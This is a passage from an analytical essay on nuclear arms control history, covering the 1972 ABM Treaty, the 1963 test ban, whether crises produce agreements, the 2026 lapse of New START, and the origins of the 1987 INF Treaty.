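In London in February 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told British ministers that it was "obscurantism and misanthropy" to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper. But the notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) also record him saying that he understood how defences led the other side to build more offensive weapons, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very costly.

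Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed Kosygin again in June 1967 at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected limits on missile defence alone. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* reports that he said he would agree if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara and Johnson replied that they had meant both. Kosygin and Johnson had the same exchange two days later. At lunch that day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin also said that discussing budget cuts during the Vietnam War "could not be more than academic". Johnson kept asking for a time and place for talks but did not get one.

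That September McNamara announced a light ABM system, officially to defend against China. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted 52 to 34 against withholding ABM funds for a year, as recorded in Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*. In July Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to hold talks, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed them.

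President Nixon replaced Johnson's system with a similar one called Safeguard, planned for twelve sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding its first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Burr (2001) writes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw Safeguard as a bargaining chip to win concessions on Soviet offensive missiles. When the talks opened that November, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, warned against an ABM race and did not rule out a complete ban.

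In April 1970 the United States offered several options, including one that would have let each side defend only its capital. Kissinger apparently expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped persuade Congress to pay for more sites. But the Soviet delegation welcomed the idea almost at once. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, then worried that Congress would find out and turn further against Safeguard.

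American negotiators spent much of the next two years trying to improve on terms Moscow had already accepted. They asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, then for two to one, while Moscow insisted on equality. The treaty Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and they reduced this to one in 1974. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. Congress soon closed the only American one, in North Dakota.

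### Why Moscow signed

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders worried about Safeguard. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) reports Semenov's warning that even a thin defence might grow into one that made a first strike easier. *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (Unredacted, 2017) says Moscow had a strong reason to start talks because it wanted to avoid a worse missile race.

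In January 1970 the State Department advised that if Safeguard looked unlikely to go ahead, Moscow's incentive to limit ABM systems "might be reduced almost to the vanishing point". This was an American guess about Soviet motives, but it is fairly persuasive because Secretary of State William Rogers wanted to ban ABM systems and had no reason to exaggerate Safeguard's usefulness.

Cost and changing views of defence mattered too. Kosygin was complaining about the expense seven months before McNamara announced any deployment. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for Moscow, probably because it had realised that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. A government that has lost faith in its own defences gives up little by limiting them. But it may still fear that a richer rival with better computers will succeed, so Soviet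 leaders could easily have doubted their own defences and feared Safeguard at the same time.

The bargaining-chip explanation does not easily account for how quickly Soviet leaders accepted low limits in 1970. Congress was openly reluctant to pay for Safeguard, so if they had wanted only to stop it, they could have waited to see whether Congress would do so without any Soviet concession. Either they wanted limits for other reasons, or they thought Congress might change its mind. The second possibility was plausible, because the Senate debate that summer suggested that Congress might fund more sites if they protected only missile fields.

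Satellites made it possible to monitor the treaty, but the technology had existed since the early 1960s, so it does not explain the treaty's timing. Negotiators argued more about the number and location of sites than about monitoring. A complete ban would have been easier to check because any test would have broken it, but the Pentagon preferred to allow a small system and testing, and accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating in return. Fearon cautions that governments rarely negotiate seriously until they think monitoring is manageable, so the record of any negotiation will contain more haggling than worry about cheating.

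Historians have few Soviet documents from these years, so how much each motive mattered remains uncertain. Most plausibly, Safeguard helped persuade Moscow to negotiate, and Soviet doubts about the cost and value of missile defence made low limits easy to accept.

### Why Washington signed

Safeguard gained the United States less than Nixon and Kissinger had hoped. The accompanying Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers, though it did not restrict multiple warheads, where the United States was ahead. The American *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972) present the agreement as a good bargain because it interrupted "the momentum of Soviet programs" and left American ones alone. They also concede that the administration could not have got the full Safeguard system through Congress "under any circumstances".

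Opposition in Congress had already changed the Pentagon's position. Maurer writes that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, first wanted all twelve sites. By the autumn of 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two, so they began to support a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. They gave up little under the treaty, since they could not build the other ten sites anyway. Even the site that the treaty allowed at Washington was never built. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the administration quietly dropped it in the face of opposition from Congress and the public.

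The United States therefore agreed partly because its position was weaker than Nixon had wanted, which is nearly the opposite of the bargaining-chip story. In terms of the cost threshold, domestic opposition to a weapon can help a treaty, as it did here, by reducing the advantage that the government would give up.

Some of the treaty's American supporters also hoped to gain an advantage later. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of missile defence, and either party could withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Officials who favoured missile defence insisted on the withdrawal clause, although the Soviet delegation thought it unnecessary. These officials saw the treaty as a pause that would hold back Soviet deployments while American technology improved. Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, saw it as a lasting limit on a dangerous weapon, and these different expectations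 allowed both groups to support the same text.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray thought bargains of this kind could not do much. In *House of Cards* (1992), as summarised by Payne (2020) in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, he argued that the hostility which makes rivals need arms control also makes it fail, and that rivals who become friendly enough to agree no longer need it. Gray concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant".

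Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies this to Russia and China. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the present international order and those two countries want to replace it, so no meaningful limits could suit all three. He favours talks with them but not negotiations. The end of New START without a successor fits his forecast, though it also fits several other theories.

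Trachtenberg uses the ABM Treaty as evidence. American officials hoped that limiting defences would make large offensive forces unnecessary, but the biggest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American ones came after the treaty. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, also concludes that the 1972 agreements spurred the arms race. This is a serious criticism of what the agreements achieved. Hostile rivals can still reach agreements, however, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and the limits on missile defence outlasted the Soviet Union.

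Egel and Vaynman answer the paradox by pointing out that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. They place the 1972 agreements and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 in calmer periods, and the 1987 missile treaty in a tense one. In their view, states do not need to trust each other, but each must believe that the other also benefits. Even known cheating need not prevent a deal. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but it still signed the missile treaty two years before it resolved the matter in 1989.

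NIPP sees such patience as a fault, arguing that Washington becomes so attached to the arms control process that it hesitates to act on violations. That may be true, but it concerns whether such treaties are wise, not whether rivals can reach them.

Gray's defenders could reply that relations must have been improving before 1987, or the superpowers would not have signed. That reply is as circular as judging ripeness by results. Researchers can avoid the circularity only by measuring hostility before talks begin, as Vaynman tries to do with votes at the United Nations.

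The claim that agreements between friendlier states are unimportant is also too strong, because relations can get worse again. Egel and Vaynman note that European arrangements for sharing military information, made at the end of the Cold War, continued to reduce risks after relations with Russia worsened. Bauer argues in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* that arms control has remained useful as it has expanded into areas such as transparency and confidence-building.

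### When a build-up brings another build-up

A rival may respond to a new weapon by building more weapons instead of offering concessions. The president's science advisers warned in 1965 that an American ABM system would encourage Moscow to add missiles and decoys. Multiple warheads were another way to get through such defences. The United States first deployed them in 1970, and the Soviet Union put them on its land-based missiles in 1974. Cameron describes how American officials then came to see large Soviet missiles with multiple warheads as the main threat to their own land-based force.

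The sequence does not prove that one programme caused the other. Gray argued in a 1976 book that Soviet weapons programmes had many motives besides the American ones. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said in 1979 that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". If they were right, American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet build-up. Bargaining chips would not have worked well either, because a rival that builds for its own reasons is less likely to stop in exchange for the other side stopping too.

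A government can also become too attached to a bargaining chip to trade it away. When the Senate seemed willing to fund more missile defense sites in 1970, Laird and Packard regretted the low limits that the United States had just proposed. They eventually wanted thousands of interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal limits. If they had backed the Pentagon instead, there would probably have been no treaty.

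## Whether crises bring agreements, from the 1963 test ban to crises that brought none

Leaders can learn how dangerous an arms race is from years of watching a rival build weapons, or from a single near-disaster. A rare, highly visible shock of the second kind is called a focusing event. Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in March 2026 that such events can change how leaders weigh costs and benefits and overcome vetoes that block action in normal times. In the cost-threshold account, a crisis raises leaders' estimates of the chance of disaster, perhaps in every capital at once.

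The best evidence that crises bring agreements is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 without success. In October 1962 they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Less than three months before the treaty was signed, President Kennedy told reporters that he was not hopeful about a test ban. The two countries and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August 1963.

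### Five years of argument over inspections

Public alarm about nuclear testing began with fallout. In 1954 an American test showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958.

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn and opened negotiations on 31 October.

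The talks soon stalled over underground tests, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow thought the inspectors would be spies, with some reason, since President Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

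A scientific mistake made a test ban even more difficult to negotiate. In January 1959 American scientists announced that underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The American scientists had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that the error took years to come to light. In the meantime it strengthened the position of Americans who wanted more inspections.

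The two sides did move closer together, though never close enough:

| Date | Yearly inspections the US and Britain wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none by the end of the year |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 (Kennedy privately authorised 5) | 2 or 3 |
| May 1963 | 7, with some talk of 6 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Still preferred a ban with inspections | None |

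### From Cuba to Moscow

The missile crisis made both governments keener on a test ban. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections in principle. He said an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and the interpreter backed him up. Talks in New York the next month failed over the number of inspections.

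On 21 March 1963 Kennedy said that his hopes for a test ban were "somewhat dimmed" but that he still had some. On 8 May a reporter asked whether he shared the general feeling that the prospects were zero. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he answered that there had been no sense of movement since December and concluded, "So I would say I am not hopeful at all." A New Zealand newspaper ran the story under the headline *Kennedy Gloomy On Test Ban* (Press, 1963). Two weeks later Kennedy said of the number of inspections, "We are not going to move."

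Kennedy had not given up, however. Kimball and Boese record in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the United States and Britain had proposed in April to send senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev agreed, and Kennedy announced the mission on 10 June in a speech at American University, where he also called for a less hostile relationship with the Soviet Union and promised not to test in the atmosphere unless others did. The Soviet government let its newspapers reprint the speech, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

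On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, met him on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered in December. The negotiators finished a text ten days later. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

Kennedy's remark of 8 May, now a standard example of misplaced pessimism, was about a ban that included underground tests and depended on inspections. He was right that the two sides would not agree on that treaty. They reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections.

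### What made the treaty cheaper

The United States and the Soviet Union already had ways to detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from outside each other's territory. Once they left underground tests out of the 1963 ban, Moscow no longer had to admit inspectors and Washington didn't need to worry much about cheating.

The smaller ban also required the military to give up less. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only vigorous testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. They accepted the treaty after Kennedy promised an ambitious programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had told Kennedy in the summer of 1962 that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let American testing continue without fear of Soviet cheating. A withdrawal clause reassured senators who feared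 that the treaty might still bind the United States if China began testing.

But both sides had proposed versions of this more limited treaty before 1963. Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one in September 1961, and the two governments offered almost exactly the final terms on 27 August 1962. Khrushchev refused each time. In November 1961 the Soviet Union itself proposed a ban in the same three environments, but it also wanted an uninspected halt to underground tests, and the West refused.

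That the terms required little sacrifice therefore explains why the two sides settled on them, but does little to explain why they did so in 1963. Khrushchev rejected the August 1962 offer two months before the missile crisis and accepted much the same terms eight months after it, so something changed his mind in between.

### China and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Cuban missile crisis is the obvious possible explanation for the 1963 test ban. The other is China, which was competing with the Soviet Union for leadership of world communism and preparing to test a nuclear bomb. Soviet and Chinese delegations were holding bitter talks in Moscow that July, during the test ban negotiations.

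While in Moscow, Harriman concluded that Khrushchev's main motive was his dispute with China. In a telegram quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *338. Editorial Note*, he wrote that this battle was Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" and that Khrushchev would use the treaty to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador something similar at a party. Time's *The Spirit of Moscow* reported that Western diplomats thought the split with China was the main reason for Khrushchev's change of course, and added that Khrushchev would not mind saving some of the cost of testing.

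Khrushchev probably wanted the treaty to help him in his quarrel with China. He does not seem to have expected it to stop the Chinese bomb. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might join the United States in acting against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest, saying that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons.

Washington cared more about the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. His advisers doubted that a test ban would stop many countries from getting the bomb, but thought it would make other measures easier. In April McNamara told colleagues that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one, even if the checks on Soviet testing were imperfect. Moscow worried most about West Germany, and about an American plan for a nuclear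 fleet that NATO allies would share. Each government could therefore see dangers in going without a treaty, and these had little to do with Cuba.

### How much the missile crisis explains

There are reasons to doubt that the crisis deserves most of the credit for the treaty. Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until late spring, and his first concession after the crisis, an offer of inspections, led nowhere. The treaty also did little about the danger Cuba had exposed, that two governments might stumble into war. The hot line agreed that June addressed this danger much more directly. Fear of fallout and the quarrel with China are more likely motives for a ban on atmospheric tests.

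The third problem is that only the last of three serious crises in three years was soon followed by a treaty, while the earlier two set back the same negotiations. In the spring of 1960 the two sides had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests, and hoped to settle both at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended that hope. In 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev resumed testing after a pause of almost three years.

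The Cuban missile crisis may still have been necessary for the test ban. Time reported in June 1963 that Kennedy regarded the cold war as a stalemate and had been planning a conciliatory speech for several months, roughly as Zartman's theory would predict after a near catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had also just finished large series of tests. The nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions in 1962, so the two countries gave up less by pausing atmospheric testing than they would have a year earlier.

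The evidence fits a modest version of the view that crises bring agreements fairly well. The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to want a test ban, and Khrushchev had a further reason to want one in the summer of 1963 because of the Soviet break with China. But they would probably have kept arguing about the number of inspections if there had been no option for a treaty that didn't need inspectors.

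### Danger without agreement

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown how dangerous they were. In June 1946, ten months after the bombings, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

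Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He cites Andrei Gromyko, who argued the Soviet case at the UN in 1946 and later judged that nothing would have persuaded Stalin to stop work on a Soviet bomb. The plan would have frozen the Soviet Union in second place while opening it to inspection. There was no agreement because the Soviet government wanted its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, more than any such deal.

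The World Disarmament Conference had failed for a different reason. About sixty countries met in Geneva in February 1932, when the Depression had made arms spending harder to afford and Japanese troops were fighting in Shanghai. Germany, disarmed since 1919, wanted equal treatment. France would not allow that without a firm promise of help if Germany attacked, and Britain and the United States would not give one. In December the main powers accepted German equality in principle, within a security system that had not yet been created. Hitler took office the next month and pulled Germany out of the conference in October 1933. By 1934 the conference had effectively collapsed.

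The missing condition was at first a guarantee for France and later a German government willing to accept limits. The case also fits Vaynman's argument poorly, since Germany's new leader pulled out of the talks less than nine months after taking office.

Some of the danger in the autumn of 1983 was hidden at the time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported American missiles in flight, and in November a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officers appear to have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took this. The public did not learn of the false alarm until the 1990s, and American officials pieced together the Soviet reaction to the exercise only afterwards,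 so neither could serve as a focusing event when it happened.

Even the public part of the crisis did not help the two sides agree. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Europe, and said they would not return while the missiles stayed. Neither side had a way out that the other would accept. The only quick result was an agreement in July 1984 to add a fax link to the hot line.

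The biological weapons protocol is a better test, because a deadly attack came just after the deadlock. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had secretly run a huge programme in breach of the convention, so the need for checks was hard to deny. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

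Weeks later someone began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died. That December the United States proposed closing down the negotiating group instead of returning to the protocol. American officials evidently saw no connection between the attacks and the draft, with some reason, since the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The missing condition was a form of inspection that would find weapons work without revealing much else. The attacks did not provide one, and the government spent heavily on its own biodefences instead.

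### The end of New START

New START expired on a date both governments had known for five years, since using the only extension it allowed in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*.

President Trump said at the time that this "sounds like a good idea". According to Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026), no formal negotiations followed, and Moscow complained that it no longer knew whom in Washington to talk to. By January Trump's view, or at least his tone, had changed. In an interview quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026), he said, "If it expires, it expires," and added, "We'll just do a better agreement."

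New START expired on 5 February 2026 with the Russian offer still unanswered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Hours later, Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said that Russia was grossly violating it (DW, 2026).

Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits would mean a vast build-up for China or vast cuts for the other two, and unequal limits would bind China by treaty to a smaller arsenal. The dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen in November 2026 has no timetable, and they announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

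China's reluctance explains why there is no successor treaty, but not why Washington let the old limits lapse, because the one-year offer did not need China's consent. The offer also required no new inspections or Senate vote, so it was about as easy to put in place as an arms control deal can be. But compliance could not be checked on the ground, which may have counted against it. The missing condition seems to have been an American president who preferred keeping the old limits to holding out for different ones.

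People who believe that inaction has to look harmful before an agreement becomes possible can therefore cite New START as support. The wars in Ukraine and Iran made the world more dangerous, but no event in those months made the loss of this treaty feel like an emergency in Washington. Moscow claimed to be in more of a hurry. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

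### Three crises outside arms control

With AI in mind, Chatham House studied why some crises lead to lasting rules and others do not. It compared the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers and demand a ransom.

| | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Banks failed in all the major economies at once | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, hit at random | More than 7 million recorded deaths, and governments blamed one another |
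| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | A new British cyber security centre, but no international body in charge | The World Health Organization, which could not enforce anything |
| Understanding of the cause | Widely shared | Clear to specialists | Disputed |
| Authority to act | Emergency powers | Trusted technical experts | Weakened by public distrust |
| Result | Tougher international banking rules and a new Financial Stability Board | Reforms in Britain, little internationally | A pandemic agreement with many gaps and non-binding parts |

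Chatham House concludes that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held together: the harm was symmetric, capable institutions already existed, people understood what had gone wrong, and a few authorities could act fast. It considers future crises most likely to produce durable rules when they meet the first three conditions and, instead of the fourth, occur in a field where people already accept the judgement of technical experts.

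These conditions are sensible, but none of the three cases involves arms control. After 2008 every major government wanted working banks, whereas a state negotiating over weapons may want to keep them for use against a rival. Banks already reported to regulators, and the new rules did not require countries to reveal military secrets. The agreements were also easier to count as successes because Chatham House does not consider whether a hostile state would cheat on them.

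Three cases cannot establish a rule. A crisis can either meet or fail to meet each of the four conditions, which makes sixteen possible combinations, and three crises cover at most three of them. Chatham House also drew the conditions from the same cases it uses to illustrate them, knowing how each had turned out.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 seems to have met the four conditions about as well as the Cuban crisis did a year later, yet it helped to end the pause in nuclear testing. A war over the city would have devastated both sides, test ban talks had been running for almost three years, nobody doubted what the danger was, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were both in power.

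Two nuclear shocks better support the view that crises bring agreements. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, according to Chatham House, governments quickly agreed on binding nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had held up. Robichaud writes that exporters reacted to India's first nuclear test in 1974 by agreeing that year on a list of equipment they would sell only under international inspection. They also began meeting in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

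Neither case required rivals to give up weapons they wanted. The suppliers could tighten their rules without asking India, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and was ready to inspect. A crisis probably helps most when the countries it frightens can act without the consent of the country that caused it.

### The selection problem

People who want an ambitious treaty often list earlier ones that experts had called impossible. Such a list shows that pessimists can be wrong, but not how often, because it leaves out the treaties that experts called impossible and that never came about.

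Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed treaties and governments sign five of them within five years. An author could write an accurate chapter on each of the five, but the experts would still have been right about the other 95. Those 95 get little coverage because they failed as expected.

Lists of agreements that followed crises have the same defect. Here are some invented figures for pairs of rival states:

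| | Two-year periods | Agreements signed | Share with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| No recent crisis | 160 | 24 | 15% |

In these figures, crises make no difference to the chance of an agreement. A historian who started from the treaties would still find six that came soon after a crisis and could tell a persuasive story about each. The historian could tell two such stories even if only two of the 40 periods after a crisis had produced an agreement, which would mean that crises made agreements less likely.

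Cases chosen because they failed are also a poor guide to how often crises lead to agreements. The cases from Geneva in 1932 to New START in 2026 show that danger alone is not enough to bring an agreement, but they do not show that crises usually achieve nothing.

Vague forecasts are also hard to judge. Kennedy never gave a number for "not hopeful at all". If he meant a one in ten chance, a treaty should follow about one in ten such forecasts, so a single treaty is little evidence that he misjudged the odds.

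Robichaud cites Moeed Yusuf's survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, an overwhelming majority of which treated the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries as inevitable. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The survey is stronger evidence of excessive pessimism than a list of famous mistakes, because Yusuf looked at forecasts from the whole period and not only at those that went wrong. Even so, the warnings may have helped prevent the spread they predicted. Kennedy wanted a test ban partly because he feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers.

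*Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, covers both successes and failures in cooperation between the superpowers. It classes the nuclear testing pause of 1958 to 1961 as a success that ended in failure. A handful of chosen cases can show how cooperation breaks down, but not how often it does.

### A study that would measure it

Researchers would have to start with proposals instead of treaties. They could list every formal offer of arms limits that one rival made to another between, say, 1945 and 2020, including the many now forgotten. Before looking at what happened to each offer, they would collect forecasts that officials, journalists and outside experts wrote at the time.

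They would also need to decide in advance what counts as the same agreement. The 1963 treaty is a failure if the proposal was a ban on all nuclear tests, but a success if it was any limit on testing, in which case Kennedy's pessimism looks much worse. A reasonable rule would record full and partial success separately, within a set period such as five years. This would give the share of dismissed proposals that later succeeded, which a list of surprises cannot provide.

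To test the effect of crises, a second group of researchers would identify them without knowing whether an agreement followed, perhaps by the amount of newspaper coverage and the level of military alert. They would need a separate category for scares like the one in 1983, which leaders may have felt but the public did not. Researchers would then compare proposals that followed a recent crisis with similar proposals that did not, allowing for how hostile the two states were, how easily they could monitor the limits and whether either had a new leader.

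The main obstacle to testing whether crises bring agreements is finding enough cases. Suppose that 5% of proposals succeed in normal times and that a crisis doubles this to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 430 proposals from normal times and 430 from crises to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If a crisis tripled the rate to 15%, about 140 of each would be enough. Vaynman found only about 225 agreements in three centuries. Proposals are far more common, but governments often repeat them, and because repeated proposals are not independent, the study would need more than these estimates.

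Researchers could do a smaller version of this study. The disarmament committee that began meeting in Geneva in March 1962, and the bodies that replaced it, kept records of governments' proposals. Researchers could code all of these, match them with forecasts in the press and in declassified files, and at least find out whether proposals called "impossible" led to agreements closer to one time in five or one in a hundred.

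## Why the 1987 missile treaty was signed after being thought impossible

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is useful for comparing explanations because the United States proposed its central idea in 1981, and Moscow refused it for years before accepting it. Historians have records from both capitals, but the archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed.

### The missiles and the offer

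In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could carry three nuclear warheads about 5,000 kilometres. It could reach all of Western Europe but not the American mainland. West European governments worried that a US president might not risk American cities to answer an attack on theirs.

Soviet leaders seem to have given little thought to this reaction. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry. He recalled that a few defence chiefs decided on the SS-20 without expert advice, under heavy pressure from the design bureaus and factories.

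NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to arm and negotiate at the same time. The United States would seek limits through talks and, from late 1983, place 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles in five European countries. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker point out in *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021) that the decision was at least as much about holding the alliance together as about the SS-20. Moscow worried most about the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets in about 15 minutes and might kill the leadership before it could respond.

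On 18 November 1981 President Reagan proposed the zero option, in which the United States would cancel its planned deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. The United States had no comparable missiles in Europe at the time, so the Soviet Union would have given up hundreds of working weapons while the United States gave up only a plan.

### Who thought it impossible

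Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, told colleagues that the proposal was "not negotiable". Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that Haig also worried it would look like a cover for an American build-up. At a National Security Council meeting six days before the announcement, Haig suggested aiming for "the lowest possible number" of missiles instead. Reagan and his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, objected. Haig said he agreed that zero was the ultimate goal, and Weinberger replied, "then we should say so."

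In an interview published by the diplomatic oral history archive ADST, Thomas Graham, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled that people saw the offer as "impossible and ridiculous" and did not believe the Soviet Union would accept anything close to it. They also thought on-site inspection was unattainable, because Washington had never before demanded it in strategic talks with Moscow. The Soviet government immediately called the offer a "propaganda ploy", according to Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative*.

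Some of the offer's backers were counting on a refusal. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who promoted it, said Weinberger hesitated at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", which would have stopped the American deployment. Graham called the zero option "a formula for stalemate". Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said he knew firsthand that some of its designers expected Moscow to refuse, which would clear the way for the missiles. The directive that made the offer official policy gave negotiators no fallback position.

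The offer was also useful for countering the huge protests in Western Europe. The evening it was announced, Richard Burt of the State Department told a peace activist, with a chuckle, that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners.

Most of this evidence comes from later recollections, but from supporters of arms control as well as Perle. It does not show that Reagan was bluffing. Fischer writes that Reagan called for abolishing nuclear weapons about 150 times as president, and his advisers repeatedly tried to talk him out of it. The historian Ronald Granieri, in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, thinks Weinberger sincerely supported zero too. Someone could prefer zero, expect a refusal and be content with either result.

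Haig was right about the offer as it stood in 1981, because Moscow never agreed to trade existing missiles for planned ones. By 1987, the zero option meant that the United States would also have to destroy hundreds of missiles it had built.

### Two years of talks without a deal

Negotiations opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. The Soviet side proposed ceilings that counted British and French nuclear forces and left no room for new American missiles.

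In the summer of 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods above Geneva. Neither government had authorised it. The United States would give up the Pershing II but deploy cruise missiles, the Soviet Union would keep SS-20s in equal numbers, and British and French weapons would not count.

Graham says that Reagan was fairly well disposed to the compromise until Perle, who had been out of town, persuaded Weinberger to ask for a second meeting and attack it. Peter Swiers, then at the State Department, remembers wider opposition, with his own department also rejecting the compromise. Swiers thought that mobile missiles would be too hard to count, and that the allies had committed to the zero option at American insistence and could not be abandoned. Moscow did not take up the compromise either.

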